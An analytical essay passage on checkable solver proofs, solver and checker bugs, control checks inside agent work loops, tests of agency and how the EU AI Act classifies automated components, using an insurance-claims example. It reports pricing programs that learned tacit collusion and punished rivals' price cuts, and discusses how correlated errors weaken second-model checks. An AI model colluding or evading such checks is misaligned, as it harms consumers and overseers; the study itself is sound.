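Proving that B and C are optimal means showing that no list covers more than €3,000 in 60 minutes. Whether such a list exists is a yes-or-no question, the kind that a satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, is built for. Its variables are either true or false. Each constraint is a clause, a list of alternatives at least one of which must be true. The solver looks for values that make every clause true. If such values exist, the problem is satisfiable; otherwise, it is unsatisfiable.

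Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny unsatisfiable problem with two variables:

```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not-y
3.  not-x or y
4.  not-x or not-y
```

A solver might begin by guessing that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but this breaks clause 2. So x can't be false, and the solver records this as a new clause, "x". With x true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and this breaks clause 4. The solver has no guess left to change, so the problem has no solution.

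Modern SAT solvers do much the same with very large sets of clauses. They guess a variable's value and follow its forced consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they work out which earlier choices caused it, add a clause that rules out that combination, and go back to an earlier point in the search. The new clause prevents the solver from trying the same combination again elsewhere in the search.

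If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by putting the values into the clauses. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to check because it comes with no values to test. To make it checkable, solvers can write out a proof as they run, which is mostly a list of the clauses they learned. The most common proof format, DRAT, records each clause that the solver adds or deletes. It has been the only format in the main SAT solver competitions since 2014, according to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021).

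A program that checks a DRAT proof still has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each step. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced a format called LRAT, which adds this information as hints. For Philipp's problem the LRAT proof has two steps:

```
5.  x                    hints: 1, 2
6.  (the empty clause)   hints: 5, 3, 4
```

To check step 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 fail, so x must be true. Step 6 is a clause with no alternatives. To check it, the checker takes x from clause 5, gets y from clause 3 and finds that clause 4 fails. A clause with no alternatives can never be true, so the problem has no solution.

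The checker never has to guess, so it can be a much smaller program than the solver, small enough for people to prove it correct. It can also run at the same time as the solver. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that every set of 30 points, no three in a line, contains an empty hexagon. The solver sent each part of its proof directly to a verified checker. This added little time and avoided storing huge files.

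The same approach works for optimisation problems. The solver outputs a list that covers €3,000 and a proof that no list covers more. Philipp added proofs of this kind to clingo, a solver for problems written as logical rules, which made solving take about 16% longer.

### Solvers have bugs too

Solvers are large, complicated programs, and a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" looks the same as a correct one. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) counted earlier reports of wrong answers from two leading solvers that handle numbers and text as well as true and false values. Z3 had fewer than 150 in over three years, and CVC4 had fewer than 50 in over eight. Those counts are low for such heavily used programs, but the study's own tests then found more wrong answers from both. Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues tested seven mature solvers on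 automatically altered problems in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) and found 29 previously unreported critical bugs.

Philipp found more bugs in November 2026. In one example, Z3 had to find a set that contains 0, uses only the numbers 0 to 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set of all four numbers is a solution, but Z3 reported that there was none. Clasp, the search program inside clingo, reported that some small problems had no solution when they had two, and in a related case reported an answer as optimal when a better one existed. The clasp bug affects only problems written by hand in an intermediate format or produced with other tools, because clingo's own translator avoids the pattern that triggers it. Clasp's developers fixed the bug within three days of Philipp's report.

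The checkers had faults as well. One widely used checker, drat-trim, treated any number that began with a zero as octal (base 8), so it read "010" as 8 instead of 10 and accepted a proof that a solvable problem had no solution. This is very close to what happened with "02/03", except that drat-trim is a fixed program and would make the same mistake every time.

To guard against these faults, Philipp accepts a solver's result only if a verified checker accepts its proof. AI coding agents wrote the checkers, and separate proof software verified them. Two independently written checkers accepted the proof in all but 31 of 15,693 runs of clingo. If a checker rejects a proof, the answer may still be right, but the user has no proof of it. This approach would also strengthen Torlak's results about Cedar, which depend on a correct solver.

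Even a valid proof can mislead. A new solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw temporary assumptions. When the only contradiction in a problem came from a withdrawn assumption, Sundance wrongly reported that the problem was unsatisfiable and produced a proof. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the problem Sundance had read, though not for the one the user had asked about. Philipp's remedy is for the checker to read the original problem itself and check that the proof applies to it.

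### One question and a fixed form of answer

Claim A went wrong in much the same way as the Sundance proof. Each component gave the right answer for its input, but one of the inputs was wrong. The validator checked whether 2 March is on or after 10 February, and it is. The classifier estimated how closely the form resembled past frauds, and the resemblance was weak. The solver looked for the list that covered the most estimated risk in an hour, which was B and C.

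Somebody decided beforehand what question each of these components would answer and what answers it could give. The validator accepts or rejects, the classifier gives a number between 0 and 1, and the solver returns a list of claims. This is useful for the insurer, which can decide in advance what to do with every possible answer. But none of the three can report that the hospital's date is ambiguous unless somebody has added that as a possible answer and given the component the hospital's letter. Adding more components of the same kind, all working from the same form, would not have helped.

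The agent was free to open the receipt, which made it possible to catch the error but not likely.

A component that contains a language model can still give answers in a fixed form. If a program calls a language model once and accepts only "fraud" or "not fraud", the rest of the system can use it as a classifier. Its errors may be harder to explain than those of a formula with two weights, but it has just as few possible answers.

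### Inside an agent's work loop

On the claims desk, the agent finishes before the other programs start. In many systems, such programs run inside the agent's work loop instead. Roitman identifies three places for them on each turn. Before the agent acts, a classifier can choose a tool for the task. After the model requests an action, another component can decide whether it is safe to run. Once the action has run, a third can check the result and decide whether the agent should continue.

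In Roitman's hypothetical example, an agent that makes three such decisions per turn needs about 60 over 20 turns. Roitman wants them to add less than a second in total, which leaves under 17 milliseconds for each. The specialised models in the survey typically take 10 to 70 milliseconds, so only the faster ones would meet that target. A language model that took half a second to five seconds per decision would add 30 seconds to five minutes.

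Rule validators fit well between the request and the action. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March a commercial service that does this with the policy language Cedar. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the customer's policies before the tool runs. Earlier in the turn, it can also remove from the model's tool list any tool that the policies would always deny. Because the policies are outside the agent's code, a manipulated or mistaken model can't override them.

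AWS separates two kinds of fact in these policies. In its example of a discount for large orders, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order size comes from the model's request. The rule can limit the size to permitted values but can't verify that the customer ordered that much. The insurer's rule has the same weakness, because the date of 10 February comes from the insurer's policy records but 2 March comes from the agent. Even inside the agent's loop, the rule would check the same two dates and accept the form.

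A check after the action has the same limits if it covers only the form, as the agent's check for gaps did. A better check would compare the form with the letter.

Another common arrangement accepts a fast classifier's answer if its confidence is above a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a slower model or a person. This saves a lot of money if most cases are easy and the confidence is well calibrated, but it requires the second model to make different mistakes from the first. Rao and Callison-Burch, whose work Roitman cites, tested this on judging tasks. Where the fast model was most confident and wrong, language models gave the same wrong answer about 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time. On the claims desk, a second model that also tends to read dates as day-first would probably confirm 2 March.

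Sometimes the fast component chooses actions rather than only checking. Roitman describes Jev-Mobile, a system for operating a phone, in which a large model occasionally sets a goal and a fast model called Jev chooses each action but can only pick from the options on the screen. Jev-Mobile completed 79% of its test tasks, compared with 84% for a system in which the large model chose every step, and reduced the average cost of completed tasks by 73.4%.

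## What makes a component an agent

A language-model agent contains a language model by definition, so the definition can't show whether the language model matters. If a solver or a pricing program shares whatever makes agents hard to supervise, a rule written only for agents won't cover that program. Researchers have proposed tests of agency that could apply to any program, and four of them cover most of the debate. They concern whether a component controls its next step, how its behaviour is best explained, whether it adapts when the effects of its actions change, and how much agency it has. Below, "agent" still means a language-model agent, and a component "has agency" by a test if it passes, whatever its mechanism.

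### Control over the next step

A component passes the control test if, while the system runs, its output determines what the system does next and when it stops. It fails if a programmer fixed the order of the steps beforehand. Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is a version of this test.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier scale that divides control of program flow into five levels.

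| Level | What the model's output determines | The program in outline | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the flow | Print the output | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path runs | If the output is yes, run path A, otherwise path B | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with which arguments | Run the function that the output names | Which functions are on offer |
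| Multi-step agent | The next step, and whether there is one | While the output says to continue, run the next step | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself | Write new code and run it | Nothing |

The travel insurer's document reader is a multi-step agent on this scale. A single model call that labels a claim "fraud" or "not fraud" is a simple processor if the software only stores the label, but the same call is a router if the software uses the label to decide whether to send the claim to the claims officer.

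Mitchell and colleagues argue that people take on more risk with each level of control they give up, and that nobody should build systems at the top level, which write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The qualification matters because a coding agent may write new code inside a harness that blocks the network and every folder but one, so that people give up control of the code but still control what it can reach.

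The main difficulty with the control test is deciding what counts as a choice by the component. No programmer listed the guesses that a SAT solver makes on a particular problem, or the points where it backtracks. A programmer did write the procedure that selects them, but a language model also follows a fixed procedure, which multiplies and adds stored numbers to score the next token. The difference is that training set those numbers and no person did. The test therefore depends on whether anybody wrote the rule of choice, which is worth knowing but isn't the same as who controls the flow. If a programmer could record the document reader's next action for every possible context and paste the whole list into an ordinary program, that program would do exactly what the agent did, yet it would arguably fail the test.

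The test works well for everyday purposes. An engineer can usually apply it by reading the code alone, and two engineers will mostly agree on the result.

### A goal or a rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency through how an observer predicts what something will do. An observer taking the *physical stance* works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer taking the *intentional stance* predicts by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would serve those desires. The observer can take the intentional stance whether or not the thing has a mind, as long as the predictions are good. By the explanation test, then, a system has agency if an observer can predict its behaviour better from a goal than from a rule that maps inputs to outputs.

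Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They compare two families of explanation for the same sequence of actions:

```
D = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, rule d)
G = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, goal u)

P(goal-directed | behaviour) = G / (G + D)
```

D is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over many possible input-output rules with weights w_d. G is the same average over many possible goals. For each goal, the system is assumed to take one of the best available actions usually and a worse one sometimes. The last line is Bayes' rule, with both families equally likely at the start.

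The experiment used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A rule could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in the cell ahead, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Each goal was to reach a particular balloon. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Rules (−ln D) | Goals (−ln G) | Probability of a goal |
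|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Less than one in 200 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon shows that a system can act quite inefficiently and still look goal-directed if its destination is hard to reach by accident. The random path gets 8% because the calculation divides all the probability between two explanations, even when both are poor.

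Orseau and colleagues also informally discuss two of the standard examples. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The other example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a high level. The network proposes a move from the current position without looking ahead. Written as a rule, it is a huge list of numbers, but the much shorter goal "win at Go" predicts its moves.

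Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this kind of calculation uses only what a system actually did. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe would seem to be trying to stop the water. The rock may be a poor example, since "stay still" is a very short rule and might be shorter than any description of a goal. But the objection is sound for less obvious coincidences. Suppose the insurer pays every claim under €100 without review, and this year that happens to keep its total costs as low as possible. The goal of low costs fits the behaviour perfectly, but the rule would still pay these claims if fraud among them doubled. Kenton and colleagues add that when a system has only a few possible outputs, such as accept and reject, describing its goal can hardly be shorter than describing its rule.

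The result also depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues accept. If they had left the magenta balloon off the list of goals, the straight path to it would have looked more like the work of a rule. They also set aside Dennett's third approach, the *design stance*, predicting that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. The insurer's staff surely use this approach to predict the rule validator.

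### Adaptation to changed effects

Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects, provided it had some way to find out about the change. A rock blocking a pipe fails this test because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but on the icy floor it ends up where it was heading only 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. The chances of reaching it are

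```
going right:  0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
going left:   0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30
```

so the mouse should go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change over repeated trials will go left. The figures also swap if the ice begins to carry the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would carry on as before.

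The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The model has a variable for each event and another for each *mechanism*, the rule by which an event depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether any others change in response. If a change in the ice or the cheese alters the rule by which the mouse moves, then the mouse's move is a decision. The same method can identify the goal. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its goal was the cheese and that its position was only a means of getting it.

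An ordinary thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they hold that the process of training a program by trial and error has agency, but the finished program generally doesn't, because it no longer changes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name "functional agency", which covers how a system functions and leaves open whether it experiences anything.

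The insurer could try the test on its document reader. Suppose a fault makes the form-filling tool drop the last two digits of every amount, so that a request to enter €4,800 saves €48. Once the saved form is in its context, the model might enter €480,000 to compensate, or report the fault. A fixed workflow that writes the amount and moves on would save €48 every time.

A sceptic could say that even the agent did not adapt, because its parameters stayed the same and only its input changed. On that description, it followed one fixed rule from contexts to outputs, much as a thermostat follows one from temperatures to switch settings. The same problem arises with a solver whose input includes the time each review takes, since its list changes when those times change. A programmer can therefore make almost any program pass the test by including a description of the program's effects in its input.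 A thermostat with an extra switch for "heater reversed" would pass for that one change. Kenton and colleagues concede something close to this, that their method's result depends on which variables the modeller includes and how finely the modeller divides them.

The test still works despite this objection, but only if whoever applies it states which change is in question and how the component could learn of it. The modified thermostat can adapt to only one change, which its designer foresaw, whereas the document reader might adapt to a fault that nobody at the insurer had foreseen, though it might also fail to notice it.

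### Agency by degrees

The three tests so far give a yes or a no, at least in principle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead score a system from 0 to 5 on four scales:

| Scale | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does one task by itself | Does most tasks, but needs people for critical decisions | Does everything without oversight |
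| Efficacy | Has limited effects inside a simulation | Has limited effects on the physical world, or larger ones through people | Has near-complete control of a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | Pursues one goal directly | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Generates its own goals |
| Generality | Does one specific task | Works in several different domains | Does every human cognitive task |

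The autonomy scale adapts one that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change and where it acts, so a small effect in the physical world can score as high as complete control of a simulation. A system that scores zero does not count as an agent, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require an agent to have a goal and be able to affect its environment.

They give four examples:

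| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models in the table are old, and today's agents would probably score higher. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect profiles to shift anyway, because a model's score depends on its tools and setting.

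That flexibility also weakens the method as a test of what a component is. Giving the insurer's document reader a payment tool would raise its efficacy without changing its mechanism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want this result, because they mean the profile to track risk. But the profile mixes a component's kind with its permissions, and someone who sees only the scores can't separate the two.

The efficacy scale also has a gap. It defines "mediated" environments as those where a system acts only through people, and "physical" ones as those that involve tangible objects. A program that automatically pays travellers when a flight is late fits neither definition. Finally, a profile does not set a threshold for counting as an agent. A board that wants a person to approve whatever agents do must choose one, such as an autonomy score of 3 or more, which brings back a yes-or-no test.

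### Six difficult components

The table below applies the tests to six components. The last column gives rough scores for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, in that order. Another assessor could easily score several of them a point higher or lower.

| Component | Control | Explanation | Adaptation | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Borderline | No | 1, 3, 1, 1 |
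| Single model call that labels a claim | No | Borderline | Only to effects that its prompt describes | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| Model calls in a fixed workflow | No | Borderline | Only to effects that its prompts describe | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Solver rerun every minute on fresh data | No | Yes | Only to effects that appear in its data | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Pricing program that learns by trial and error | Partly | Yes | Yes while learning, no afterwards | 3, 1, 2, 1 |
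| Agent that writes a workflow and leaves it to run | Yes while writing, no afterwards | Yes while writing, no afterwards | Yes while writing, no afterwards | 3, 3, 3, 2 |

The thermostat scores 3 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, because even limited effects on the physical world earn that score.

The single model call is borderline on explanation for the same reason as AlphaGo's policy network. The description "gives the label an investigator would give" is much shorter than a list of the model's parameters, but the call has only two possible outputs, so there is little for a goal to explain. Putting several such calls into a fixed workflow adds steps but gives the model no control over them.

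Suppose the insurer reruns the solver every minute as claims arrive and the officer finishes reviews. The solver's list affects which claims remain in the queue, so its output influences its later input. This brings it close to Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent. It still fails the control test, because a timer starts each run and the program always solves, sends the list and waits. But it passes the explanation test more clearly than anything else on the claims desk. Its goal is written into its input, and "cover the most risk in the time available" predicts its list for any queue, whereas "fill in the form correctly" would not have predicted the document reader's entry of 2 March.

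### Pricing programs that learned to collude

The learned pricing program comes from an economics experiment. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. There were 15 possible prices, and a situation consisted of both firms' latest prices, so the table had 225 situations and 3,375 values. After each period the program updated one of them:

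```
new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a)
              + α × [profit + δ × highest Q(s', a')]
```

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program set, and s' is the situation that followed. The number α determines how far one new result shifts the estimate, and δ, normally 0.95, is the weight on future profits. The programs set prices at random at first and gradually switched to choosing the price with the highest value in the table.

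Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and generally stopped a session once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured profits on a scale from 0%, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit of a monopoly. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, although nobody had told them to collude and they could communicate only through their prices.

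To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first ended up worse off. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a cut, and they learned to set almost competitive prices.

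No language model was involved, and no programmer wrote the strategy. The goal of long-run profit also explains the programs' behaviour much better than a rule does. The finished rules varied considerably between sessions, and the researchers had trouble describing them. But in one setting they examined closely, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's in about half the sessions, and on average the programs earned only 0.2% less than they could have.

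The result of the adaptation test is less obvious, because the punishment looks like adaptation. But the researchers were testing finished strategies, so the response to a price cut was already in the table, just as "switch on" is already in the thermostat. If demand halved, a finished program that no longer learned would keep setting the same prices. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the agency was in the learning, so someone who examined only the finished program would find a table of prices for 225 situations.

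The program only partly meets the control criterion. It selects each price but can't do anything else, such as stop or look something up. The experiment shows that such programs can learn to collude, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do so in real shops, because it used a simple simulated market and learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

### An agent that writes a workflow and leaves

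*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent prepares the work and ordinary software carries it out. The agent can find an existing workflow diagram, write or edit one, attach the data it should run on, and launch or schedule it. The software then follows the diagram without calling the agent to choose the next step, although the diagram may contain an explicit step for an AI model.

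The argument for running workflows from fixed diagrams is that errors accumulate. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time. A fixed diagram at least removes the variation that comes from planning each run afresh, and people can review it beforehand. In a year-long pilot at three clinical sites, an early prototype completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. The failures came overwhelmingly from outside systems, for example when a doctor lacked permission to place an order. The pilot is decent evidence for running workflows from diagrams, but it did not measure how well agents write them. It also took place before the system had proof checks, which are still in development.

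Suppose the travel insurer used such a system. On Monday an agent writes a claims workflow that reads every date with the day first, and a manager approves it. On Tuesday night the workflow processes a thousand claims and misreads some of the dates. The running workflow fails the control test because the diagram fixes every step. The diagram is also a rule that predicts exactly what the workflow will do, and the workflow doesn't adapt to anything the diagram leaves out.

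An investigator who looked only at Tuesday night would find no agent, because the agent had chosen the faulty step on Monday. The case resembles that of the thermostat and its designer, except that here the designer is itself a program. It also doesn't quite fit the usual idea of a workflow, because the steps were fixed in advance but no programmer wrote them.

### What the language model adds

These cases suggest that a language model is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. It isn't sufficient because a single model call can label a claim without controlling what happens next. Someone who relied only on the explanation test might count that call as an agent, but would then have to count many ordinary classifiers as agents too.

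The conclusion that an agent doesn't need a language model is almost built into the tests, since none of them has to mention one. A definition that includes a language model, like the one in *AI Agent Systems*, leads just as easily to the opposite conclusion. The cases are still informative because they show that programs without a language model can pass the tests in substance. The pricing programs learned a strategy that nobody had given them. Waymo's car, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, uses radar and cameras to choose its route and respond to obstacles without human control. They rate it above both of the language models they assess on autonomy and efficacy.

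Their scores also suggest that a language model contributes generality, the only scale on which both language models score higher than both of the other systems. AlphaGo can only play Go, and the car can only drive. The document reader could move from hospital letters to flight delays with new instructions, which makes it useful to the insurer but also makes it hard to list in advance what it might do.

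### One acceptable action or several

*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) instead distinguishes agents by the fact that two of them can act differently and both be right. This undermines a common safeguard in systems of networked computers, which is to run the same program on several computers and give each the same inputs in the same order. Correct copies end up in identical states, so any difference reveals a fault. With agents, a difference may not be a fault. In the paper's example, two agents respond to a shortage of disk space, one by proposing to delete a temporary folder and the other by proposing to clear a cache, and both proposals are acceptable.

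He and Yu therefore define a set of acceptable responses:

```
Adm(s, i, C, P, E) = all acceptable pairs (action, reasoning trace)
```

The inputs are the system state s, the request i, the observed context C, the policies in force P, and the participant's retained information E, such as earlier observations and summaries. A reasoning trace is the evidence or explanation behind an action. The case is classical if the set contains exactly one pair of action and reasoning trace, and what He and Yu call post-deterministic if it contains several.

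Most of these inputs describe the task. Only E clearly describes the participant, so we may learn little from the size of the set about what kind of component is at work. At the claims desk, the solver's best list was B and C when three claims were waiting. If claim D is added, with the same value and review time as C, then B and D would cover just as much risk in the same 60 minutes, so there are two acceptable lists. A solver that breaks ties by claim letter will still return B and C every time. The task has moved from one of He and Yu's categories to the other, even though the solver is the same.

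Other researchers treat ties as facts about the problem. Calvano and colleagues set their programs to choose the lowest price in a tie. Orseau and colleagues' formula divides the probability equally among the best actions. Kenton and colleagues' mouse has two equally good moves when the ice is equally likely to carry it either way, and the tie does not change the mouse itself.

Conversely, an agent may not behave like a classical component even when a task has only one right answer. The correct date of illness for claim A was 3 February, but an agent that reads "02/03" may give 2 March on one run and 3 February on the next.

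He and Yu could reply that their set contains reasoning traces as well as actions. The agent might reach 3 February by opening the receipt or by asking the hospital, so two pairs of trace and action would be acceptable. But two SAT solvers can also prove the same result by different routes, so by that standard solvers would be post-deterministic too. He and Yu could also say that the insurer's policies should include the rule for ties, which would leave B and C as the only acceptable list. But the insurer could also restrict what is acceptable from its agent, by requiring it to copy the date exactly as the hospital wrote it. In both cases people change the size of the set by rewriting the specification, without changing the component.

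The objection therefore succeeds against the count, but not against everything in the paper. He and Yu also set a condition on the participant itself, requiring that a classical participant's retained information be empty, fixed from outside or fully contained in the program's state. They use a similar idea to set aside older randomised algorithms, in which computers make random choices to break a deadlock but otherwise follow deterministic logic.

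It helps to keep the number of acceptable answers apart from whether a component repeats itself:

| | One acceptable answer | Several acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same output every time | Validator comparing two dates | Solver choosing between B with C and B with D |
| Output can vary | Agent reading "02/03" | Agent writing a letter to the hospital |

The number of acceptable answers still helps the insurer decide how to check an output. If there is only one, the insurer can run two components and investigate any difference. If there are several, that check produces false alarms, because two solvers with different tie rules could return different lists that are both right. The insurer should then check each list separately against the time limit and the best possible total. He and Yu propose something similar for agents, in which several independent verifiers judge whether each proposed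 action is acceptable. They also warn that agents with shared training data or similar prompts can make the same mistake.

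## How the law classifies automated components

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Whether it applies to a component does not depend on any of the four tests of agency. Most of its rules concern "AI systems", and a company whose software is not an AI system has no duties under those rules, however much harm the software could do.

### What counts as an AI system

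The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and pursues explicit or implicit objectives. The system infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. It may also adapt while in use, but the definition does not require this.

In July 2025, the European Commission explained each part of the definition in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. Most parts exclude very little software. Autonomy, for instance, requires only some independence from people. A program can be autonomous even if a person types in all of its input, as long as nobody dictates the exact output. A single language-model call that labels a claim is autonomous in this sense, although it can fail the control test. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to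 regulating AI agents*, object that the Act conflates automation with autonomy.

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems from other software by their ability to infer. Recital 12, one of the introductory passages that courts use to interpret the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". It lists machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as techniques that enable inference. In the latter, a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

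The inference can take place while people are building the system, so a program's legal status may depend on its history. Suppose an analyst at the travel insurer had chosen the fraud classifier's weights, 0.25 and 2.2, by hand. The formula would then be a rule that a person wrote, and the Act would not cover it. If a training program had derived the same weights from past claims, there would be a good case for calling the formula an AI system, even though every customer would get the same score. An engineer who tested only the finished program couldn't tell how the weights were chosen. The pricing programs that learned to collude would qualify for the same reason, even after they had stopped learning.

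### The claims desk under the definition

The Commission's guidelines give a clear answer for two of the desk's four programs.

| Component | Grounds for including it | Grounds for excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its language model learned from data | None |
| Rule validator | None that clearly fits | People wrote all of its rules |
| Fraud classifier | Fraud detection trained on labelled data is one of the Commission's examples of AI | The Commission mentions logistic regression in an exclusion |
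| Solver | Optimisation methods are on the Commission's list of AI techniques | The Commission excludes some optimisation systems and some search programs |

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that an agent meets every element of the definition. But a fixed workflow that calls the same language model would meet it too, so the Act would still apply if the insurer replaced its agent with such a workflow.

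The validator compares two dates, which puts it with the database queries and ordinary spreadsheets that the Commission calls basic data processing. The Commission's guidelines are less clear about larger sets of rules. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though doctors supplied the knowledge, because the programs draw their own conclusions about a patient. However, the same guidelines later mention "non-AI medical device expert systems". If the insurer's validator grew to several hundred rules that used one another's conclusions, a lawyer could cite the guidelines to argue either that it was AI or that it wasn't.

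The argument over the insurer's classifier comes from paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The paragraph excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate well-established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The classifier is a logistic regression, so a quick reading would exclude it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, rejects this reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) responded to an earlier version of the guidelines, but the Commission kept the disputed passages in July.

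ICCL points out that paragraph 42 mentions regression only in connection with optimisation. Paragraph 45 distinguishes making a computation more efficient from adjusting a model that makes decisions, and a regression that helps make decisions about people belongs in the second category. ICCL also finds it strange that the Commission, in paragraph 42, treats many years of use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing, and says a method's age should be irrelevant.

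ICCL has the stronger argument, at least for a fraud classifier. The insurer is using regression to score its customers, not using a program to speed up regression, and the Commission's example of trained fraud detection makes no exception for simple formulas. Paragraph 49 also excludes programs whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, but its examples, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are much cruder than the insurer's classifier.

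The solver could fall inside or outside the definition. It has an explicit objective and works out its list from a symbolic description of the problem, which fits the Commission's second family of techniques. The exclusions in paragraphs 42 to 45 mostly concern machine-learning programs that make optimisation faster, and the solver contains no machine learning. But one excluded example is a satellite system that predicts network traffic and uses the predictions to divide power and bandwidth. This closely resembles dividing an officer's hour among claims, and it would be odd to exclude a system that uses machine learning while including a similar one that doesn't. The Commission also excludes a chess program that searches through moves and replies by a predefined procedure, and the solver searches through lists in much the same way. Exclusion therefore seems slightly more likely. The guidelines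 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even if a company's component counts as an AI system, it will probably have no requirements to meet under the Act. The Commission says in paragraph 63 that this is true of the "vast majority" of AI systems. Duties depend mainly on how a system is used. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for listed high-risk uses and adds transparency duties for some other systems. Nannini and colleagues link high-risk status to customer-service agents that take part in insurance decisions, but the Act's list is narrower. Its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an agent that handles travel insurance claims is probably outside it.

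According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect in July 2026 and postponed most high-risk requirements. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### No separate category for agents

The Act does not use the word "agent". The European Commission considered adding the concept through the Omnibus but decided against it, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents "are not a separate category of AI" and that the existing definitions cover them, though it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

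Nannini and colleagues think the omission was deliberate. Parliament and governments chose a definition based on what systems do so they would not have to amend the law whenever developers changed their designs.

An agent's abilities can still affect the duties of the company that made its language model. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it belongs in that group. These duties fall on the model's maker, so the travel insurer would not acquire them by putting the model in a work loop.

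### When an agent must identify itself

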